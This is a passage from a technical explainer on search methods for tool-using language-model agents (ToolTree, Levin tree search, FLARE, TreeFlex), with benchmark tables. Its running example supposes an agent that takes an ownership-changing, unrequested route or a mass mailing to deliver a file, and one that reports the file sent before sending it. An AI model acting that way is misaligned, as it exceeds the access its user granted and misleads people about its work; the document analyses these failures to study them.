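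4. *Backup.* It passes the score back to the root and updates the average of every call on the path.

The usual selection formula is UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average score from visits to node s where the search chose call a. N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of those where the search chose a. The second term is a bonus for calls the search has rarely tried, and λ sets its size. The formula has no variable for depth.

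The bonus does send the search back to a short route it has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited the root of the Dana tree 20 times and gone through list_users 18 times, with an average score of 0.8. It has tried request_access once, scoring 0.4, and search_files once, scoring 0.1. With λ = 1.4, request_access has a UCT value of 0.4 + 2.42 = 2.82, while list_users has 0.8 + 0.57 = 1.37. The next visit goes to request_access and may find the email one call later. Greedy best-first search with the same averages would have stayed with list_users.

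In 2024, Zhou and colleagues published LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which combined this kind of search with real tool execution. Yang and colleagues describe LATS as using a model to guide the rollouts, then scoring the results to drop weak branches. Their own system, ToolTree, also scores a call before it runs.

In ToolTree, a model first reads the tool's description and the drafted arguments and gives the call a score r_pre between 0 and 1. This score multiplies the bonus:

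UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ · r_pre(s, a) · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

After the call runs, the model reads the output and gives a second score, r_post, for how much that call helped. ToolTree then updates the average score Q of each node on the path using Q ← Q + (r_post − Q)/N, without first running the task to the end.

If r_pre is 0.8 for list_users and 0.3 for the other two opening calls, the order in the example changes. The score is now 0.8 + 0.46 = 1.26 for list_users and 0.4 + 0.73 = 1.13 for request_access, so the search returns to the long route. If the averages stay the same, request_access gets its second visit only after the root has had 32 visits. ToolTree allows at most 60 rounds, so that second visit would still fall within the limit.

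Pruning can keep the search from ever reaching a sequence. ToolTree drops a call before running it if r_pre is below 0.3, or if too many other calls score higher. After running a call, it does not expand the branch further if r_post is below 0.4. In the Dana task, request_access might return only "access granted". A judge scoring only that call's own contribution could reasonably give it 0.35. The search would then never generate the email that should follow, however many rounds remained.

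The method has no path cost, but a few features limit needless calls. It does not offer a call that the path already contains, which would stop an agent from running the same file search three times. The first judge is also instructed to give low scores when a call duplicates an earlier one or when a more direct tool is available. The second judge considers, among other things, whether the output respects safety constraints, but only after the call has run.

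Sometimes the longer sequence is the better one. In an example from the paper, a user shows the agent a road sign and asks how many miles it is from London to Paris. The first round reads "343 km" off the sign and answers in kilometres, which earns 0.2. Later rounds add a tool that zooms in and then one that converts units, and the answer of 213.75 miles earns 0.9. (343 km is in fact about 213.1 miles, so either the paper has a misprint or the judge was generous.)

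Yang and colleagues ran several of these methods on GPT-4o with the same budgets. GTA is a set of tasks with 14 fixed tools, and the score averages how well a method chose tools, filled in arguments, planned and executed.

| Method | GTA score | ToolBench pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a single path | 58.5 | 52.4% |
| Depth-first, from ToolLLM | not run | 54.9% |
| Best-first, from Koh and colleagues | 60.5 | not run |
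| A*, from ToolChain* | 62.5 | not run |
| LATS | 64.8 | 59.3% |
| ToolTree | 67.0 | 61.3% |

The paper claims an average gain of around 10% over the state of the art, but its tables don't support this. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, ToolTree's lead over the strongest competing method ranges from 0.3 to 3.8 points. Its lead over ReAct averages 9.6 points, which may be where the claim comes from. The ranking is plausible, but it comes from the team that developed ToolTree, and the models date from 2024. The scores also don't show whether the successful sequences were longer than necessary or whether a user would have objected to them.

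### Discounting later rewards

A designer who wants Monte Carlo search to prefer short sequences can discount the final score. Each call multiplies the score by a factor γ below 1, so a sequence of n calls with final score v is worth γⁿ · v. ToolTree does not use this discount.

A mild discount may not be enough to make the search choose the short sequence. Suppose a judge gives the finished two-call sequence 0.7 and the finished four-call sequence 1.0, perhaps because the long one ends with a tidy copy of the report in the mail. With γ = 0.9, the short one is worth 0.9² × 0.7 = 0.567 and the long one 0.9⁴ × 1.0 = 0.656, so a search that compares these values still returns the long one. The short sequence wins only if γ² is below 0.7, or γ is below about 0.84.

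A short sequence with score v₁ beats one that is k calls longer with score v₂ when γᵏ < v₁/v₂. If the goal test only passes or fails sequences, any two that pass have equal scores, and any discount favours the shorter one. This discourages needless calls, but it would also favour publish_folder, which needs only one call. With γ = 0.9 and equal final scores, the mass mailing is worth 0.9 and the polite request 0.81. A stronger discount increases the ratio between them.

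### Unreliable scores

All of these rules work better with accurate scores, but some need accuracy more than others. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, where each step is a piece of written reasoning, without tool calls. The scores came from a *process reward model*, a model trained to rate each step of a solution.

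If such a model ranked every possible next step correctly, a search could simply take the best step each time. If only its scores for finished solutions meant anything, the search should ignore the rest and compare finished solutions. The experiments suggest that the truth lies in between. On 23 sets of problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
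|---|---|
| Write eight full solutions, keep the one with the best final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search (keep the four best partial solutions at each step) | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

None of the tree searches did significantly better than the plain method, and the two that came close generated more than twice as many tokens. Greedy best-first search reached a finished answer only 53% of the time, while generating eight times as many tokens as the plain method. It seems to have kept going back to early steps because they scored better than later ones. The same rule can also send a search too deep when scores rise along a path, as happened in the Dana example.

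Cinquin and colleagues also tried multiplying each score by M − d, where M is the maximum depth and d is the current depth. They meant this to favour deeper states, but the factor as printed shrinks with depth and so favours shallow ones. This version had an accuracy of 48.1%.

The step scores were less reliable earlier in a solution, where a tree search relies on them most. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Monte Carlo search in this study scored only finished solutions, which may explain why it continued to perform well.

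Cinquin and colleagues tested whether tree search was limited by having too few candidates to choose from. In a search that takes the best-scoring step each time, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. They also designed a rule that keeps sampling while the expected improvement over the best score so far exceeds a set threshold, and it reached 71.4% at best. At least one of eight sampled solutions was correct in 79.8% of cases, so the model often produced correct answers that were not selected using the scores.

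It is unclear how far this carries over to tools. The study used only one model and one reward model. Unlike a reasoning step, a tool call also returns an output that a judge can inspect. Greedy best-first search did not collapse in the ToolTree comparison and beat ReAct by two points on GTA, though the sequences there are short.

Koh and colleagues found that better scores helped their web agent considerably. On the 200-task subset, it succeeded 28.5% of the time when the judge gave one verdict per state and 37.0% when 20 verdicts were averaged. The success rate rose to 43.5% when the benchmark's own success check replaced the judge. That check gives no credit for partial progress, so the 43.5% figure does not show how well a search with perfect guidance would do.

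Judging errors seem to hurt ToolTree less. Yang and colleagues corrected the judge's mistakes in recorded searches on ToolBench. The judge, GPT-4o, had made the wrong decision 25.8% of the time, but correcting all of these decisions raised success only from 51.9% to 54.7%. Correcting its rejections of good calls alone added 2.2 points, while correcting its approvals of bad calls added 0.6.

Wrong rejections also make pruning favour shorter sequences by accident, whether or not the user would accept them. Suppose a judge checks every call before and after it runs, and each check has an independent 7% chance of wrongly rejecting a good call. A sequence of two good calls has to pass four checks and survives with probability 0.93⁴, or about 75%. A sequence of four has to pass eight and survives about 56% of the time.

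## When a probable long sequence is reached before an improbable short one

In the Dana task, the intended sequence has two calls and a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the model's policy. The unintended sequence has four calls and a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.3024. A search that uses these probabilities directly, without scores from a model, has to balance length against probability. For one such search, an exact condition determines when it reaches the long sequence first.

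### Ranking by probability alone

The simplest rule is to expand the most probable node on the frontier. Suppose an agent that has searched the files once is certain to search them again, so every node on that branch has a probability of 0.3. The nodes on the unintended route have probabilities of 0.6, 0.42, 0.336 and 0.3024, all above 0.3, so the search follows that route to the end and returns its four calls.

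If the last call had a conditional probability of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the whole sequence would have a probability of 0.2856. The search would then expand file searches forever, without ever finishing the unintended sequence or trying request_access.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) prove in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* that a search that expands the most probable node first may never reach a goal with a probability of 1/4 or less. In their example, the root has two children, each with a probability of 1/2. One child leads to an endless chain in which each node has a single successor, so every node on the chain also has a probability of 1/2. The other child leads to a tree that splits in two at every level, so the first nodes below that child have a probability of 1/4 each. The search never tests them because the next node on the chain is always more probable.

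Their remedy is *Levin tree search*, which adapts an idea that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It expands the node with the lowest

cost(n) = d(n) / π(n),

where d(n) is the depth of the node and π(n) is the product of the probabilities of the calls that lead to it. A chain of repeated file searches now gets more expensive with every call, so the search eventually leaves it.

The root has depth 0 here, so depth equals the number of calls. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) use this convention in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* and call it very slightly better than the original, which counted the root as depth 1 and so used the cost (d + 1)/π. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) still use the cost (d + 1)/π in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*.

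### The order in the Dana task

With the same assumption about file searches, the search meets the main nodes in this order:

| Node | Depth | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| list_users | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| search_files | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| change_owner | 2 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| search_files, second time | 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| copy_file | 3 | 0.336 | 8.9 |
| request_access | 1 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| search_files, third time | 3 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
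| send_email, unintended route | 4 | 0.3024 | 13.2 |
| send_email, intended route | 2 | 0.09 | 22.2 |

The search returns the four-call sequence. By then it has expanded request_access, but the email that would complete the intended sequence is still on the frontier. Testing nodes as soon as the search generates them would not change the result, because the search expands copy_file before request_access.

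The cost never falls along a path, since each call adds to the depth and cannot raise the probability. Every node on the way to a cheaper goal is therefore cheaper than the dearer goal, and the search completes the cheaper sequence first. So a long sequence L comes before a short sequence S if

d(L) / π(L) < d(S) / π(S).

If L is k times as long as S, it comes first when it is more than k times as probable. The unintended sequence is twice as long as the intended one and about 3.4 times as probable, so it comes first.

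A search can reach a long sequence of likely calls before a short one that contains a single unlikely call. For eight calls with a probability of 0.9 each, the sequence's length divided by its probability is 18.6, so the search would still reach them before the two intended calls. For nine such calls, the ratio is 23.2, and the search would reach the two intended calls first.

If request_access became more probable at the expense of search_files, the order would reverse once the probability of request_access passed 0.168. With the older formula, (d + 1)/π, it would reverse at about 0.20. Both formulas give the same order for the original numbers, but they give different orders between those two thresholds.

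Levin tree search doesn't check what the user would accept, although the policy may reflect it. Suppose the agent also has publish_folder, the one-call mass mailing that breadth-first search returned. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, again taken from search_files, its cost is 100 and Levin tree search never reaches it. If the probability were above about 0.076, the search would try publish_folder before any other sequence that reaches Dana.

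### The bound on expansions

Levin tree search expands at most 1 + d(n\*)/π(n\*) nodes up to and including the goal node n\* that it returns. To see why, let C be the cost of n\*. Every node the search has expanded by then costs at most C. These nodes form a tree, and each of them except the root lies on the path to at least one leaf of that tree. The path to a leaf n contains d(n) nodes besides the root, so

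nodes expanded ≤ 1 + Σ d(n),

where the sum runs over the leaves. Each leaf has d(n)/π(n) ≤ C, which means d(n) ≤ C · π(n). Therefore

1 + Σ d(n) ≤ 1 + C · Σ π(n) ≤ 1 + C.

The last step holds because a run that follows the policy can pass through only one of the leaves, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

For Dana, the bound is 14 nodes. If the unintended route did not exist, the search would reach the intended one within 23 nodes. Orseau and Lelis (2021) prove in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that for any policy and any search algorithm, there are trees on which the algorithm needs almost as many expansions as the bound allows.

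The bound limits how much work the search does before it reaches a goal, but a shorter sequence may still exist. Orseau and Lelis state that they want to solve problems quickly and do not require an optimal solution.

In practice the sequences need not be long. Orseau and colleagues tested the 2018 algorithm on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Their policy, a neural network, solved about 65% of levels in a single attempt.

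| Method | Levels solved | Average moves | Longest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | 1,000 | 39.8 | 106 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 1,000 | 51.6 | 185 |
| Up to 200 sampled attempts of 200 moves | 881 | 47.9 | 196 |
| Up to 512 sampled attempts of varying length | 884 | 54.8 | 3,267 |

The sampling methods found longer solutions on average even though they presumably failed on the harder levels. Levin tree search expanded about twice as many nodes as LAMA overall, but two levels accounted for most of its total, and it expanded fewer than LAMA on the other 998. The paper doesn't report the shortest possible solutions, so we can use the table to rank the methods but not to tell how many unnecessary steps their solutions contained.

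### Other ways to weigh length

A designer can replace depth with a sum of costs, g(n). Orseau and Lelis generalise the rule to g(n)/π(n), with an optional heuristic factor. If change_owner costs 4 and every other call costs 1, the unintended route scores 7/0.3024 = 23.1, and the intended one is reached first because it scores 22.2. The cost needed for change_owner depends on the policy. If the model were twice as likely to take the unintended route, that route's total cost would have to roughly double to keep it behind the intended one.

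Another common choice removes the penalty for length. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) studies a best-first search that ranks a node at depth k by π(n)^(1/k), the geometric mean of the probabilities along its path. On the unintended route this score rises from 0.6 to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.74, so the search goes straight to the end of that route. As long as list_users has probability 0.6, the search never expands request_access, whatever probability request_access has.

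The experiments in that paper suggest that the choice of search rule modestly affects how often a search succeeds. With 256 steps per theorem and an ordinarily trained model, best-first search proved 23.8% of 458 theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Independent attempts proved 21.2%, Monte Carlo tree search 20.3% and depth-first search 19.2%. Training the model with the search budget in mind raised the best-first figure to 26.9%. Any proof that Lean verifies counts as a success, so this setting has no equivalent of an agent completing a task by a route the user would reject.

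Milestones can also help a search reach long sequences sooner. If a sequence has twenty calls, each with a probability of 0.5, the search effort is 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million. A search that could recognise the halfway state and restart there would face two problems of 10 × 2¹⁰ each, about 20,000 in total. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) develops a search that in effect restarts from every node and divides its effort among the nodes by weight. Tuero and colleagues derive the weights automatically, from clusters of connected states or from learned estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. The weights are only as good as the signs of progress behind them, and becoming the owner of Dana's folder would probably look like a milestone.

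### Stopping at the first success

Many systems keep no tree. They run the policy from the start and, if the run fails, they run it again until one passes the goal test. (Keeping many runs and choosing the best by score is a different procedure.)

Suppose each run ends in an unintended success with probability p, in an intended success with probability q, and otherwise fails. The unintended sequence comes first if it turns up on the first run, or on the second after one failure, and so on:

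p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p / (p + q).

For Dana, this is 0.3024/(0.3024 + 0.09), or 0.77. Length doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through p and q, because a sequence with more calls has more chances to go wrong, or through a limit on calls per run. With a limit of three, the four-call sequence could never finish, so the intended one would always come first.

Length also matters when the attempts run in parallel. If ten runs start together and make their calls at the same pace, any run that takes the two-call route finishes before any that takes the four-call route. At least one run takes the two-call route in 61% of such batches, so the unintended four-call route comes first in only 38%, compared with 77% when the runs happen one after another.

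The formula implies that the first success is more likely to be unintended on a hard task than on an easy one, even if the agent takes the shortcut equally often on both, because intended successes are rarer on the hard task. Suppose an agent takes an unintended shortcut in 2 runs out of 1,000, so p = 0.002. On an easy task where the intended route succeeds with q = 0.2, the first success is unintended 1% of the time. On a hard task with q = 0.001, it is unintended 67% of the time.

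These percentages are shares of the cases that end in success. The easy task takes about five runs on average and the hard one about 333. On the hard task, a system that gives up after ten runs would return nothing 97% of the time and an unintended sequence about 2% of the time.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that p and q don't change between runs. These assumptions fail if the agent remembers earlier failures, or if an earlier run has already changed the folder's owner. The calculation also fails when p and q are averaged over different tasks. If half the tasks are like the easy one and half like the hard one, the average q is about 0.1, and the formula gives 2% unintended first successes. The true figure is 34%, because nearly all unintended first successes come from the hard tasks.

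### Many versions of the same route

Levin tree search and repeated sampling can reach different sequences first under the same policy. Suppose copy_file can put the copy in any of 100 folders and the model is equally likely to choose each one. Each of the 100 unintended sequences then has a probability of about 0.003, and its length divided by its probability is about 1,300. Levin tree search ranks each sequence separately by this ratio, so it returns the intended sequence first. The combined probability of the unintended sequences is still 0.3024, so repeated sampling still produces one of them first 77% of the time.

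The split can also delay the intended sequence. If request_access requires a written reason, and the model has 50 equally likely ways to word it, each version of the intended sequence has a probability of 0.0018 and a cost of about 1,100. The model is still as likely to ask for access, but the search reaches that request much later. This is a serious problem for language models because their calls are text, and free text can nearly always be worded differently. A search could merge calls that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities, but it would need a way to judge which calls are equivalent.

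Orseau and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a tree splits in two at every level and half the nodes at depth d are goals. If both branches are equally probable at every split, Levin tree search has to expand at least 2^d nodes, which is over a million at depth 20. Sampling with a limit of 20 calls per attempt has a one-in-two chance of success each time, so it finds a goal after about 40 calls on average. Levin tree search does better when there is only one goal, because it never repeats a sequence.

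The search can also skip a node if it has already reached the same state with at least the same probability, which would remove the repeated file searches. But this is safe only if the policy depends on the current state alone. A language model's next call depends on the whole history of the run, so the model may continue differently from the same state depending on how it got there.

### Short routes that the samples leave out

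In the cost table, expanding the root generates all three opening calls, but a system that samples its candidates may miss some. With 5 independent samples, request_access is missing 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, and with 20 samples it is missing 12% of the time. A search can't reach a node that was never generated, whatever its ordering rule, so when request_access is missing, even breadth-first search would return the unintended sequence.

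The search can reach a sequence only if each of its calls is sampled at the right node. With 5 samples per node, the tree contains the intended sequence 41% of the time and the unintended one 99% of the time, even though the unintended one is twice as long. The policy therefore affects the result both by determining which calls enter the tree and by ranking them.

Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing the policy with a uniform one so that unlikely actions keep some probability. If a task has ten possible calls at every point and the uniform policy gets half the weight, the length of any two-call solution divided by its probability is at most 2/(0.5 × 0.01) = 400, however low a probability the model gives it. This works for Sokoban, which has four moves, but a language model has no list of possible calls to spread the weight over. A harness does list its tools, so a designer could mix in a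 uniform policy for the choice of tool and leave the arguments to the model.

### Levin tree search with language models

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) apply the method to text in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*. Each step is a "thought", a short piece of reasoning or a written action. The search samples three thoughts at each expansion and removes duplicates. It leaves the remaining probabilities as they are, because rescaling them to add up to 1 would make three weak candidates look as good as three strong ones elsewhere in the tree.

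The tests cover stacking blocks (Blocksworld), logical deduction (PrOntoQA), and sorting five numbers by swaps. The models are small, open-weight versions of Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2 (7 billion). The main comparison is with a depth-first search guided by the model's probabilities and, except in sorting, by the model's yes-or-no evaluation of each thought.

| Task | Model | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
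|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 4 steps | Llama, 8 billion | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocks, 12 steps | Llama, 8 billion | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Blocks, 4 steps | Qwen, 7 billion | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| Deduction | Llama, 8 billion | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Deduction | Qwen, 7 billion | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Sorting | Llama, 8 billion | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search was more accurate than depth-first search in 21 of the 28 combinations of task and model and tied in the other 7, with several of the ties at or near zero accuracy. The budget for each combination was large enough for depth-first search to finish an answer every time, so its lower accuracy came from wrong answers. Pendurkar and Sharon attribute these to depth-first search committing early to one branch.

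The budget counts generated thoughts, and a thought counts twice if the model also has to judge it. In further tests of the 3-billion-parameter Llama at a range of budgets, beam search with three states per level roughly matched Levin tree search on two-step block problems but fell behind on harder ones, where expanding three states at every level used up the budget. Depth-first search was slightly ahead at one budget, 15 thoughts on the four-step problems, because it tends to finish sooner.

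Pendurkar and Sharon also adapt the bound to a sampled tree. The search expands at most min d(n)/π(n) nodes before it reaches a finished answer, where the minimum is over the finished answers in that tree. If each expansion draws at most b samples, the search generates at most b times that many thoughts.

This bound applies to reaching any finished answer, whether or not it is correct. The search stops at the first thought that ends a solution, such as a line beginning "Answer:", and a program checks the result only afterwards. A tool-using agent would have the same problem if the search treated its final message as the goal. Suppose that after one failed file search, the model has a 0.6 chance of writing that the report is on its way. The two-step sequence ending in that message has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and a cost of 11.1, so the search reaches it before either sequence that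 actually sends the report.

### Temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. Pendurkar and Sharon varied it in the cost function without changing how thoughts were generated. On four-step block problems with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, a temperature of 0.01 gave the best accuracy after 5 seconds (4.5%) but only about 8.5% after 20 seconds. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 started lower and reached 10.5% to 12%. At 2.0, the search behaved more like breadth-first search and reached only about 2.1% after 20 seconds.

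In the Dana task, temperature alone can reverse the order. These costs apply it to whole calls and treat the probability left over after each listed call as belonging to one other call:

| Temperature | Cost, unintended route | Cost, intended route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 93.1 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 13.8 |

At a temperature of 2, the search reaches the intended sequence first because it is short. Flattening the probabilities this way would also raise the rank of a one-call route like publish_folder, and it caused the search to lose most of its accuracy on the block problems.

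Many commercial models do not expose the probabilities needed for these calculations. A system can estimate them by sampling the next call repeatedly and counting, much as ToolChain\* does with its ten proposals. The estimates are least reliable for unlikely calls. Ten samples would miss request_access 35% of the time, making its estimated probability zero and its cost infinite.

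## Search directed by the model itself

Most deployed agents use none of the search rules described so far. The model continues a single run and chooses in its reasoning whether to go on, retry a call or try something else. In the Dana task, the model might write that it could ask the folder's owner for access or look for another copy of the report, and then call search_files. If it finds no copy it can read, it might go back to the idea of asking the owner.

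### The frontier in a single run

When the model directs its own search, it searches in a loose sense: it generates alternatives, follows one and may try another later. The closest thing to a frontier is the set of options in the run's text, plus any the model could still generate. No program keeps a list of these options, so the model may never return to one it set aside, and it may generate a new one after twenty tool calls.

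The model can also drop an idea before acting on it. Rejecting change_owner in its reasoning uses some tokens and leaves the folder unchanged. But if the agent makes itself the folder's owner and then decides to ask for access instead, it still owns the folder.

Abandoned attempts also stay in the context, so a failed call can change the probability of every later call even if it changed nothing in the environment. This often helps, since an error message shows which approach won't work. But three failed file searches could make request_access more likely, because searching has not worked, or make a fourth search more likely, because the run now looks like one in which the agent searches files. The cost table for Levin tree search assumed an extreme form of the second effect.

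Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, argue that stale text also obscures the evidence a model needs, but they support this only indirectly. They trained an ordinary single-context agent to answer research questions, and its accuracy was 41.5% with a context limit of about 33,000 tokens and 42.7% with a limit of 254,000. Clutter may not be why the larger limit helped so little. Late in training, the median run reached 25,500 tokens under the lower limit and 29,100 under the higher one, so most runs stopped before reaching their limit.

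### How reasoning models explore

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) tested whether reasoning models search systematically. It defined a systematic exploration as one that makes only legal moves, reaches a goal, and has no unnecessary steps, meaning that removing any step would break the chain or lose a goal or a dead end. The models had to write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could check every step.

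One of the eight tasks was to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. As the number of orderings grew, all six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, eventually found a smaller share of them. Models also went back to the wrong branch or retried what had already failed. One model, trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, kept computing 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 and getting 19. Another repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Lu and colleagues suggest this happens because a model keeps its search as a single sequence of text, with no stack to record where to return and no list of visited states.

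In a word-search puzzle from *LongReasonArena* (2025), a model traced an average of only 4.9 distinct paths through the letters. In one example, it kept rechecking old paths and never returned to the branch with the answer.

Lu and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of such lapses. Suppose that reaching a solution takes d two-way decisions, that the model keeps the right branch in view with probability q each time, and that there are m solutions. The chance of finding at least one is

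1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

For q = 0.9 and ten solutions, this probability is nearly 100% at depth 5, 77% at depth 20 and 6% at depth 50, so a model that looks thorough on short tasks can still fail on long ones. The formula treats the solutions as independent, so it overestimates the probability when they share early branches, where a single lapse loses several of them.

The models in that study date from early 2025, and the fixed format may have hindered them. A newer study suggests a different weakness, that models make little use of the deeper parts of their search. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board and used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into search trees. The trees' maximum depth averaged 1.8 moves, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for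 people. Models that considered more candidate first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the number of first moves considered.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its tree. One predictor rated only the board straight after each candidate move. Another rated the boards at the ends of the tree and worked backwards, assuming each player picks the best reply. The shallow predictor was more accurate for every model. When only one predictor was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times. Cutting selected paragraphs out of the reasoning supported the same conclusion.

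The study had to exclude models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning. It also used a board game, which gives no tool output between moves. If the result carries over to tool use, an agent could write out the bad consequences of a sequence of calls and still pick the call that looks best now.

### Greedy choices and FLARE

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy. In each state, the agent takes the action that scores highest when each step is judged by itself. They prove that this can fail with an example in which action *a* scores higher than action *b*, but *a* leads to no reward and *b* leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent takes *a* and gets 0, however large M is.

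Keeping more candidates doesn't fix this. Suppose a beam search keeps the best B partial sequences, and the agent can choose among B + 1 useless actions that each score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The useless actions fill the beam, and the search discards the good one before any evidence for it appears. A wider beam also fails if there are enough useless actions to fill it. An agent that looks one step past each action sees the reward that follows the good one and chooses correctly.

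Lookahead has the same weakness for rewards beyond the steps it covers. An agent that adds up the rewards over the next k steps leaves out a reward at step k + 1. In a task of H steps, it can miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ such rewards, which is five for a 21-step task with k = 3.

These are worst cases, and they depend on scores that ignore future steps. A reasoning model can think through an action's consequences before taking it, so its choices may not be greedy, though the four-in-a-row results give some evidence that they are.

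The paper's method, FLARE, adds a search before each action:

1. A model proposes a few actions in each state, and a Monte Carlo tree search simulates sequences of up to three steps by default.
2. A model compares whole simulated sequences and scores them. The search passes each score back to every action on the path.
3. The agent executes only the first action with the highest value, and then plans again from the new state.

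Replanning after every action limits the damage from a bad score. The method does need a way to simulate what each action would do.

In the main tests, an agent answers questions by following links through a graph of facts. Each question comes with part of the graph, which includes a path to the answer. The accuracies below are averages over four models and two agent frameworks. The traps are actions that Wang and colleagues identified as scoring well immediately but leading to bad outcomes.

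| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | First action is a trap | Recovers after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search answered more questions than the one-step agent but fell into the traps more often. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, and all of them failed when the forced action was a trap. In five of six comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing one step at a time.

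The tool-use test was ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text commands. ReAct alone succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% with beam search and 77.8% with FLARE. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% with no explicit search. Wang and colleagues say that this model partly looks ahead, but its result is still hard to reconcile with their claim that better reasoning can't make up for missing planning.

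In the Dana task, a three-call simulation would reach the email on the intended route but not on the unintended one, which needs four calls. If the score depends on whether Dana has the report, FLARE would ask for access. If publish_folder were available, the simulation would also find that one-call route, and only a lower score from the scoring model would count against it.

### TreeFlex: choosing among saved states

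FLARE still uses a formula to decide which branch to explore next. TreeFlex, which Li and colleagues developed at Meta, leaves that decision to the model. The harness saves states, and one language model works in two roles. In *Reflection*, it sees the task and a short summary, or card, of every saved state, and decides where to work next. In *Execution*, it sees a single path and does the work. A search goes as follows:

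1. Reflection selects the root and writes an instruction for the first piece of work.
2. The harness restores the selected state, and Execution carries out the instruction with the usual tools.
3. Execution saves its progress as a new node with a card, or proposes a final solution, which also becomes a node. If the context fills up, the harness requires a save.
4. Reflection reads the result. It either approves a proposal, which ends the search, or selects any saved node and writes the next instruction.

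Each node covers a segment of work that can include many tool calls. When the harness restores a node on coding tasks, it brings back the files and usually the full text of the path to that node. On research tasks, it restores only the cards along the path. The execution context contains nothing from other branches, so failed attempts there don't clutter it.

The saved nodes act as the frontier, but they have no fixed order and no scores. Li and colleagues give two reasons for this. A node's usefulness changes as the agent finds evidence on other branches, and a score doesn't tell the agent what to do when it reaches the node. Reflection can also return the agent to a node it has already expanded.

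In one run, the task was to name a song whose video appeared in a December between 2013 and 2016. In the first segment, the model suggested the right song, Yann Tiersen's "Porz Goret", without evidence for the date. In the next, it found press releases from December 2015 but wrongly concluded that they conflicted with the task. Reflection then went back to the root to look for another song. When that search found none, Reflection returned to the node with the press releases, and in a new segment the model recognized that 2015 was within the range.

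Li and colleagues tested TreeFlex on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The main competitor, FoldAgent, gives subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. The coding model almost never used a branch with FoldAgent's released prompt, so Li and colleagues also wrote a step-wise prompt with instructions to use small branches.

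| Task and model | System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, Qwen3 (4 billion) | Single context (ReAct) | 36.2% | 41.5% |
| | FoldAgent | 33.1% | 42.8% |
| | TreeFlex | 43.6% | 48.8% |
| Coding, Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | FoldAgent | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| | FoldAgent, step-wise prompt | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| | TreeFlex | 51.1% | 54.9% |

The coding result is less impressive than it looks in the last column. Before training, TreeFlex led the step-wise FoldAgent by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Training widened that lead, but about half of the increase came from FoldAgent getting worse.

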